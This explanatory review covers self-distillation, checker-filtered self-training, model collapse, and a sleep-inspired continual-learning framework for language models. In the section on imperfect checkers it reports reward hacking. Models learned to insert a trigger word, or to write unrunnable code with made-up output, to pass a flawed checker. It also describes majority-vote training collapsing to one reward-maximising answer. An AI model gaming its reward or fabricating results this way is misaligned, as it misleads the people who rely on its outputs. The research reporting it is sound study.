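Forgetting was also uneven. Training on mathematics improved scores on similar problems and often maintained or improved scores on very different tasks. The largest losses were on moderately different tasks, such as a set of difficult science questions, where the score fell from 62.9 to 58.7 per cent. These tasks may be similar enough to mathematics for the training to affect them but too different to benefit from it.

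### Learning new tasks and keeping old abilities

Studies of self-distillation often change several things at once, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) varied three choices separately over 1,200 training runs: the source of the training responses, how quickly the teacher follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. They measured acquisition (the accuracy gained on a new task) separately from retention (the change in accuracy on general tests).

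How quickly the teacher followed the student had the largest effect on acquisition. Following more quickly helped up to a point, which depended on the task and the model, and was harmful beyond it. This could explain why some studies found a moving teacher better than a frozen one while others found the opposite. Reversing the KL divergence reduced retention in one of the two models but not the other.

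Zuin and colleagues found that switching from the student's responses to the teacher's made almost no difference to retention. This challenges the usual explanation of why on-policy training forgets less, because retention should have dropped if on-policy data were the main protection against forgetting. Both cases used the same teacher prompts, so the protection may come largely from having a teacher close to the original model. That would fit Shenfeld's measurement of 0.68 nats, which was also a property of the teacher.

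Whether the student or the teacher wrote the response did matter for acquisition when a task contradicted what the model already knew. In one such task, all the numbers were in base nine, though the question did not say so. A student that always calculates in base ten gives the teacher only base-ten working to correct. When the teacher wrote the response, the student saw complete solutions in base nine and learned much more from them than from corrections to its own attempts.

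Ordinary fine-tuning still reached the highest accuracy on most of the new tasks, but the models lost more of their general ability. When models had learned the new tasks equally well, most versions of self-distillation preserved more of that ability than ordinary fine-tuning did.

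## Self-training with a checker that keeps only outputs that pass

In this approach, a model's responses are tested and it trains only on those that pass, whereas in self-distillation a teacher corrects every response. A good checker can steadily improve a model, but one that keeps passing the same kind of mistake can teach the model to make it more often. Models that check their own responses usually improve at first and then get worse.

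### From STaR to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model often solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. Checked self-training takes advantage of this by repeatedly sampling several answers to each question from the model and training it on the ones a checker accepts.

Zelikman and colleagues used this loop in *STaR* (2022) to teach a model to reason step by step. According to *Generative Reward Models* (2024), the method needs questions with known answers but does not need worked solutions. The program keeps the model's reasoning whenever it leads to the right answer.

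Singh and colleagues developed a similar method, ReST-EM, in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). In each round, their model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 math problems. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Escaping Collapse* that both methods started each round of fine-tuning from the original model, so only the training data changed between rounds.

The main successor is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, traces the term to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and credits DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method. The method updates the same model after every batch of questions, so one run can include hundreds or thousands of rounds.

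It also learns from failures. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common version then compares the answers to the same question:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each failing answer has −1.73. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

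In all these methods, the model produces the training material. The outside information consists of the questions and the checker's verdicts, which usually depend on an answer key or a set of tests.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right, and a checker passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so 87 per cent of the passing answers are right. If the model learns to match that rate, 97 per cent of the answers that pass in a second round will be right.

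If the checker passes 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If it passed both equally often, the multiplier would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change. Strictness alone doesn't help, because a checker that passes 9 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones has the same multiplier, and the model has to write ten times as many answers to get the same amount of training data.

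The calculation for the second round assumes that the checker still catches 80 per cent of the remaining wrong answers. This is reasonable if its errors are independent of the model's, but not if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one in five wrong answers comes from a misconception that the checker always passes, and the checker rejects all the other wrong answers. It still passes 20 per cent of wrong answers in the first round, which again gives 87 per cent. After that, the checker passes every remaining wrong answer but still rejects a tenth of the right ones, so each later round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9.

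| Rounds | Right answers (%), independent errors | Right answers (%), shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 87 | 87 |
| 2 | 97 | 86 |
| 3 | 99 | 85 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 48 |

Measuring the checker's error rates before training would not reveal the difference, because they start out the same.

### Checking as a remedy for collapse

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested whether checking prevents model collapse. The researchers trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct values for 20 per cent of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60 per cent of the matrices. But the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19 per cent, so the network often failed to pick out the good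 answers it had produced.

They then trained new networks on the original network's answers. Without checking, even 10 million answers produced a network that did worse than the original. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. Imperfect checkers also produced networks better than the original, as long as they rejected about half of the wrong answers.

Their theory covers a simpler problem, in which a model sorts cases into two categories and has unlimited data. If the checker passes a share φ of right labels and a share ψ of wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before checking is below

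1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The checker that passes 90 per cent of correct labels and 20 per cent of wrong ones reaches its limit when 82 per cent of the labels it receives are wrong, because half of the labels that pass are then wrong. Below this limit, the trained model makes no errors, because a simple classifier with enough data can learn the majority pattern and ignore the exceptions. Above it, most of the labels that pass are wrong, so the model learns the opposite of the correct labels.

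A stronger model can be a worse checker. Feng and colleagues generated news summaries with Llama-2 and trained a new copy of it on a selection of them. Selecting with the stronger Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting at random, but selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability produced a model better than the original. They suggest that this method selected examples that were easy to learn from. The selection also drew on news articles the original model had not trained on, so some outside information entered even without an outside checker.

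If the model never answers a question correctly, the checker has no answer to keep. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin and colleagues add an outside source that answers the questions the model failed. They prove that the model eventually answers almost every question correctly, even if only a small share of the outside answers are right. If one in ten is right, their theorem guarantees, with high probability, that at least 95 per cent of the model's answers will be right after 58 rounds. With 10,000 questions, the model would need to write about 175 answers to each question in every round.

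The guarantee assumes that the quality test is perfect and that the model fits its training data exactly. The source must also get a tenth of the remaining questions right in every round, even when only the hardest are left. A human expert might manage this, but a fixed set of answers could not.

### What models learn from imperfect checkers

Real checkers pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that software tests can miss unusual cases and that checkers can fail to recognize alternative solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers but passed no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and passed 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so each round would multiply the odds of a right answer by only about 2.5. Adding more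 of these judges may not help much, because their errors overlap. In one study, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Random errors mostly slow learning. In reinforcement learning, they multiply the average update by φ − ψ, which is 0.7 for the checker that passes 90 per cent of correct outputs and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write programs and found that its best test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5 to 30 per cent. However, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of the questions were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

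Checker errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that also passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to solutions that were mostly correct. When it was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly", 0.6 per cent for "python" and 85.6 per cent for a checker without errors.

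The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. A checker that rarely passes wrong answers at first can still cause a collapse if the model finds a reliable way to get wrong answers past it. Wrongly rejecting right answers was less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. For instance, when a checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

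A checker can also be slightly biased without such a loophole. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this case for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* and proved that a model retrained on checked samples eventually converges on the checker's own estimate, which they call the checker's "knowledge center".

For example, suppose a model is estimating a number whose true value is 10, but the checker treats 11 as correct and passes anything between 9 and 13. The model's estimate starts at 8, and its samples scatter around the estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The samples that pass average about 9.5, which becomes the new estimate. The next two rounds give 10.0 and 10.3, and the estimate eventually settles at 11. The model is most accurate after two rounds, and further rounds make it less accurate. Making the checker stricter would change how fast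 the estimate moves, but it would still settle at 11.

Yi and colleagues also retrained an image model that was first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of checking, it produced sharp digits, while a model retrained without a checker produced badly degraded ones. So even a biased checker can be very useful when the model starts out much worse than it.

### When the model is its own checker

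Developers don't always have an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the program rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two sets of mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

On a third, harder set of about 17,400 problems, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave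 0 as its final answer, and also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel.

Rewards can be mostly correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong, which makes the early gains less surprising. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of the problems, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. When a model is unsure, its wrong answers usually differ from one another, so most of them don't match the majority and correctly receive no reward.

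*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) replicated the rise and fall with five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra word lowers the total probability. Rewarding certainty about each word led to repetition. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable for the 600 steps tested, but training on 512 or more collapsed.

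Ding (2026) offers an explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Training on one problem makes the model more certain of its favourite answer to that problem. But a bias that affects all the problems, such as a preference for answering 0, gets reinforcement from every problem at once. With more problems, the model trains on each one less often and takes longer to settle on separate answers, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins above about

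N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the initial size of the bias, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. In a small language-model-style network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) also conclude in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that how much errors have in common matters more than how often they occur. They scored how closely the direction of a training update matched the direction given by the correct answers, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The score stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20 per cent of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share according to response length. Majority voting also scored about 1, because its mistakes on different problems had almost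 nothing in common and cancelled out.

But they followed training for only about 20 steps, and even then errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. A small shared bias like this could grow as Ding describes.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay collapse. Developers can stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers. They can also keep using the original model's majority answers instead of updating them, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. Fixed answers worked about as well as updated ones in these experiments, but Wilson and colleagues found that fixed answers gave a much weaker training signal.

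A small amount of outside checking may work better. Gupta and Joshi report that one model averaged 35.40 when the majority answer had to pass a formal proof check, compared with 35.56 when it was trained with the correct answers. In another study, obtaining correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

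### Loss of variety and the debate over new abilities

Even a perfect checker can reduce variety. If a model solves problem A on 60 per cent of attempts and problem B on 5 per cent, 32 attempts at each give about 19 correct solutions to A and fewer than two to B, with a 19 per cent chance of none for B. Rare methods of solving a single problem can also disappear, much as rare words do in recursive training. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis showing that repeatedly selecting outputs by reward eventually leaves only those with the highest reward.

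Researchers measure this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a single answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

averaged over the problems. The table shows an extreme case, in which training perfects A and loses B.

| | Problem A (%) | Problem B (%) | Average pass@1 (%) | Average pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 5 | 32.5 | 98 |
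| After training | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The model gives better single answers after training, but a user who can sample 64 answers and check them would do better with the model from before training.

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues for this view. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training a model on 25 single problems with a reward for confidence switched its preferred answer between right and wrong in only three cases. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models trained on self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve 0.7 per cent, though pass@1 stayed flat or rose. But neither experiment used an outside checker, which would be the source of new information.

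Random rewards provide more evidence for sharpening. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Since random rewards contain no information about the answers, the gain from them must have come from something already in the model. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Part of Qwen's gain may have come from memory of the test, since the model could complete the text of more than half the problems when given the first 60 per cent of each.

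Other results are hard to explain by sharpening alone. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each problem, the results of a majority vote would not change. Wilson and colleagues found 66 difficult problems on which a model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on different problems, the model's majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as the researchers would expect from drawing new samples alone. On a broader test, the share of correct majority answers rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote training, and to 84.5 per cent when the training used the correct answers instead. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which a trained model's single answers were right more often than the majority vote of 64 answers from the original model.

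The trained models had therefore learned something that carried over between problems. But the original models may already have produced the right answers occasionally, so this doesn't show that training let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in 10,000 to one in two, then by the strictest standard it has only sharpened an existing ability, but most users would see a new one.

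A fall in pass@k can also exaggerate what a model has lost, because pass@k counts lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random on a question with four options has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would give a better measure.

### Does sleep have a checker?

The sleeping brain selects what to replay, but nothing known tests replayed content for truth. Reward and novelty influence which experiences the brain tags for later replay, perhaps through waking ripples. Because this happens before replay, it can't remove errors that arise during replay, such as a shortcut through a wall. (Behrouz and colleagues reward a language model's dreams, a step with no known counterpart in sleep.)

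Reward and novelty are also poor guides to accuracy. If true and false memories are equally likely to be rewarding, selecting by reward leaves the proportion of true ones unchanged, like a checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Selecting by reward or novelty can still help by concentrating replay on experiences that matter. The brain also needs a checker less if most of what it replays comes from real events.

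Checking a memory against existing knowledge would not be a reliable substitute, because false memories such as "doctor" in the word-list experiments also fit that knowledge. Waking experience is a better test, but it comes only after the replay.

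## Google's sleep framework for language models

In June 2026 Behrouz and colleagues, three of the four at Google Research, described a language model system that alternates between taking in text and sleeping. During sleep it first copies recent learning into more stable parameters, then writes its own texts and trains on them. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post from October 2026, presents this as a way for models to keep learning after release. The system raised accuracy on questions about a newly read passage from 31.9 to 48.9 per cent. Most of that gain comes from the second phase, training on self-written texts, which depends on a score from outside the model. The sleeping brain is not known to have a comparable check. The experiments cover too few rounds of sleep to show whether the model would remain stable.

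### Memory at several speeds

An ordinary language model has two kinds of memory: the text in its current session, which it loses when the session ends, and its parameters, which last but stop changing after training. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to the amnesia of patients such as HM, who could barely form new memories.

Their system adds memories that update at intermediate speeds. It builds on Nested Learning, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) presented in *Introducing Nested Learning*. Some of the model's layers form a chain of blocks, each with its own update schedule. In one illustration, three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps of input, respectively. Each block collects gradients from the model's input and applies them all at once when it next updates.

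A fast block learns quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. Before each update, the system therefore sleeps and transfers the block's knowledge to the next slower block. If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, ten transfers occur before the slower block updates. Fitting all ten into the same parameters would risk catastrophic forgetting, so the system gives each transfer new parameters.

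### Copying a fast block into a slower one

Each block is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that chooses which of them process each input. For every transfer, the system adds a low-rank expert to the slower block. This expert has few weights because it passes its input through a narrow middle layer. Connecting 4,096 inputs directly to 4,096 outputs takes 16.8 million weights, while connecting them through a middle layer of 64 units takes about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many.

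The transfer has four steps:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It makes two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the updated fast block, without the experts that earlier sleeps added there, and has a new expert in the slower block.
3. The teacher writes texts, and training adjusts the new expert until the student's predictions match the teacher's. All the student's other parameters stay frozen.
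4. The system applies the update, clears the added experts from the fast block and switches on the new expert in the slower one.

The new expert learns to supply what the model would otherwise lose. Suppose a much simpler model adds 3 from its fast block to 5 from its slow block, giving an output of 8. If the update reduces the fast block's contribution to 1, the new expert has to contribute 2 to keep the output at 8. In a real model, the missing amount differs for every input, and the expert learns it only for the kinds of text used in training.

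Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained only to match probabilities had the teacher's knowledge but used it poorly. They therefore also give the student the start of a text by the teacher and reward it for continuing in a similar way. The reward is

r = γm + (1 − γ)(1 − z/L)

Here m is 1 if a separate, frozen model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The number of single-token edits that would turn one into the other is z, and L is the length of the longer one. The second part counts as zero if z is above a set limit. If the meaning is the same, five edits separate two 20-token continuations, and γ is ½, the reward is 0.875. Training then maximizes

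(1 − α) · E[r] − α · E[D(teacher ‖ student)]

where α sets the balance between the two goals.

Both parts measure only how closely the student resembles the teacher. The outside information in this phase is what the fast block absorbed from recent input. Nothing tests whether that information is true, so consolidation preserves anything the model misunderstood while awake.

### SEAL, the method behind the dreaming phase

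The second phase, called dreaming, adapts SEAL, a method Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They compare it to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. A model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications. The program trains a copy of the model on the list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

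In each round of training, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. The program trained three copies of the model on each list, kept the list with the best average score for each passage, and fine-tuned the model to write more lists like those. One round required 750 small training runs and took about six hours on two high-end processors. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning the passages one at a time or all together.

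| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before any reward | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's accuracy. Adding implications that the model wrote itself raised accuracy by about six points in the single-passage test, and learning from the scores added another seven. The implications need not add any facts to the passage. The model seems to learn a fact more easily from several statements of it than from one.

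The rewarded model also wrote training material about as useful as that of GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. Reward can also change the length of the texts. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) ran SEAL for four rounds, and the lists of implications became 41 per cent longer. When the model was told to rewrite the passage instead, its texts became 26 per cent shorter.

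SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on eight passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

### How the framework dreams

Behrouz and colleagues run consolidation first and then a modified version of SEAL. While the model writes its dreams, each router picks one extra expert at random, so unrelated knowledge influences the text. The program then scores each dream using the gradient it would produce in training, and keeps the highest-scoring dreams plus a few others chosen at random for variety. Finally, it trains a separate copy of the model on each remaining dream and gives the dream a reward of 1 if the copy does better on the task and 0 otherwise. The model learns to write more dreams like the successful ones.

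Selecting dreams by gradient saves computation because the discarded dreams need no training run. In an experiment with visual puzzles, the model wrote 60 dreams per task and the program discarded 45 of them. But the gradient measures how much a text would change the model, and a false statement can change it as much as a true one, so only the task score can distinguish helpful dreams from misleading ones.

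### Where the gains come from

Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test with the same kind of model and passages. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Version | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory speeds | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
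| Without gradient selection | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Without the random expert | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

The full system gained 17 points over the base model on single passages, while SEAL alone gained almost 15. Without dreaming, the gain was less than four points. The features added to SEAL therefore matter much less than the basic idea of writing study texts and rewarding the useful ones.

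The random expert added 0.9 points with one passage and 1.5 with 200. For a score near 47 per cent on 974 questions, the standard deviation from chance is about 1.6 points. Comparisons between versions should be more reliable than this because all of them answered the same questions, but a one-point difference is still weak evidence. The full system's lead over SEAL, 2.2 and 3.0 points, is somewhat more convincing.

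None of these versions uses dreams without the reward. SEAL's results suggest that removing the reward would eliminate about half the gain from dreaming.

The task score in this experiment came from questions and answers that people wrote, although Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as self-improvement "without human supervision". The model learned from the score how to turn a passage into good training material, and it got the facts from the new passage, so it relied on outside information for both. A model in ordinary use would get new documents and conversations, but without human-written questions and answers about them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage. The model would then be checking its own work, an approach that has often worked at first and later collapsed.

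The results are less informative for the visual puzzles, which came from ARC, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. A small model from Meta succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the sleep framework and 72.5 per cent with SEAL. The test used only eight held-out tasks with five attempts at each, so the difference is 32 successes against 29. The researchers had also chosen tasks that the model could solve with the right training settings. In SEAL's version of this test, a model trained with settings designed by people solved all eight.

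### Learning two languages in turn

The best evidence for the consolidation phase comes from a test in which the model translated Manchu and Kalamang into English, having seen neither language in its original training. When it learned each language separately, versions with consolidation did at least as well as a model that kept the learning material in its context. When it learned one language and then the other, the model without consolidation lost most of what it had gained. Versions with more stages of consolidation retained more, and the version with three stages nearly matched its scores from learning each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one language.

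Other tests support the use of several update speeds. On long medical records and research papers, adding stages of consolidation improved the answers, while updating the slowest block more often made them worse. On BABILong, a test of finding facts in very long texts, the system remained accurate up to 10 million tokens, while the accuracy of its closest rivals fell sharply after about one million. The system needed fine-tuning for the test to achieve this and did much worse without it.

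The results in mathematics are less clear. Removing the extra parameters lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on three competitions from 64.8 to 63.7 per cent, and removing the imitation reward lowered it to 63.2. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Other researchers found that a closely related form of self-distillation made such models worse.

Each training step took four times as long with Sleep as with ordinary fine-tuning. But Behrouz and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics.

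### How long could it keep learning?

Learning two languages in sequence is a short test for a system meant to learn throughout its life, which might sleep thousands of times. BABILong has much longer inputs, but it measures whether the model can find particular facts, not whether it keeps its general abilities after repeated changes to its parameters. Behrouz and colleagues also do not report results on SEAL's test of learning eight passages in turn, which would have allowed a direct comparison of forgetting.

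Copying errors could grow with the number of rounds. Each sleep uses the current model as the teacher, so a small mismatch in one copy becomes part of the next teacher. Freezing the old parameters prevents new training from overwriting them, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the copies.

The other problem is space, because the slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. Faster blocks can clear their added experts after passing their knowledge on. With blocks that update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the slowest one would receive 200 new experts per million steps. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare parameters into the model from the start and unlocking them gradually, and their experiments used five small extra blocks. Any fixed reserve would eventually fill up, and the system would then have to merge or delete experts and could begin to forget again.

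A useful test would run hundreds of sleeps on a stream of unrelated documents, with no fine-tuning for the test. It would measure general skills and recall of old and new facts after each sleep, and compare the full system with one that replays stored text.

### Which sleep terms fit?

The fast and slow blocks resemble the hippocampus and neocortex in that a fast store holds recent experience and trains a slower one before the record is lost. The term "replay" also fits if it means generative replay, since the teacher generates new text.

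But the two systems protect old knowledge differently. In complementary learning systems theory, the neocortex uses the same connections to fit old and new examples. The framework freezes the old connections during a transfer and stores the new knowledge in separate ones. This prevents interference but limits how far new facts can reorganize old ones. For example, a network could store the fact that penguins swim without revising its general representation of birds.

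Behrouz and colleagues use "synaptic pruning" to mean clearing all the added experts from a fast block once their contents have been copied elsewhere. This is more like emptying a temporary folder than like the selective pruning that happens during REM sleep in mice.

The names of the sleep stages also imply more than the experiments support. Behrouz and colleagues liken consolidation to NREM sleep and dreaming to REM sleep, but they did not test whether reversing the order of consolidation and dreaming would make a difference. The brain alternates between NREM and REM sleep all night, and replay during NREM sleep is much better established than any particular function of REM dreams.

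The term "dreaming" fits in one respect: the random expert mixes unrelated memories, as many dreams do. This mixing also fits Hoel's idea that strangeness helps a learner generalize, but the random expert was one of the least important parts of the system. The most important part, keeping dreams that raise a test score, has no known counterpart in sleep. The passage is also part of the model's input while it generates dreams, which makes the process more like open-book study than dreaming.

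### Systems that dream without changing parameters

Several developers used the language of sleep in 2026. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland, appeared about a week before Google's, according to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep*. In commercial products, "dreaming" usually means revising text. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and updates its notes. Torres (2026) describes a similar process for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT Now Builds Better Memory by 'Dreaming' Between Chats*.

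These systems resemble sleep-time compute, the 2025 proposal by Lin and colleagues in which a model reorganizes its text memory between sessions without changing its parameters. This leaves less work to do when the next question arrives. But the notes can be wrong or out of date, and the model may rely on them in later sessions. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21 after the facts changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

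Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains how dreaming can correct such mistakes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the work, describes an example from the video game *Pokémon Red*. The player must cross a mountain from west to east. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote in its notes that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so it believed it had already crossed. Working from this note, it fell down the same one-way slope three times, turned back and never reached the next city.

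The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same notes. Claude compared them with the logs of its earlier sessions, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected version, it went back through the mountain and reached the city. This is a single example, but it shows why the original record is useful. The logs still contained the outside information that the notes had distorted, so Claude could check the notes against them. Google's framework has no such check in its consolidation phase, where the only standard is the model's own earlier output.

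Dreaming can also organize a large collection of documents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents built a wiki, a set of linked summary pages, from about 350,000 files belonging to a software company. They checked claims against the files and merged duplicate pages. As dreaming sessions increased from 2 to 128, the share of grading criteria on 25 questions met by answers based on the wiki alone rose from 13 to 48 per cent. Answers based on searching the original files met 53 per cent. Using both raised this to 61 per cent and saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

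More sessions helped here because each one could return to the files. The instructions also mattered. In a test with company contracts, several agents wrote to one shared table and overwrote each other's entries, so a report based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage improved after Claude reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page with exact quotations. The grading provided outside information about what the wiki should preserve, much as the task score does in SEAL.

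Rewriting does not always produce a useful summary. In one case, Claude was supposed to condense ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, but it produced a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes.
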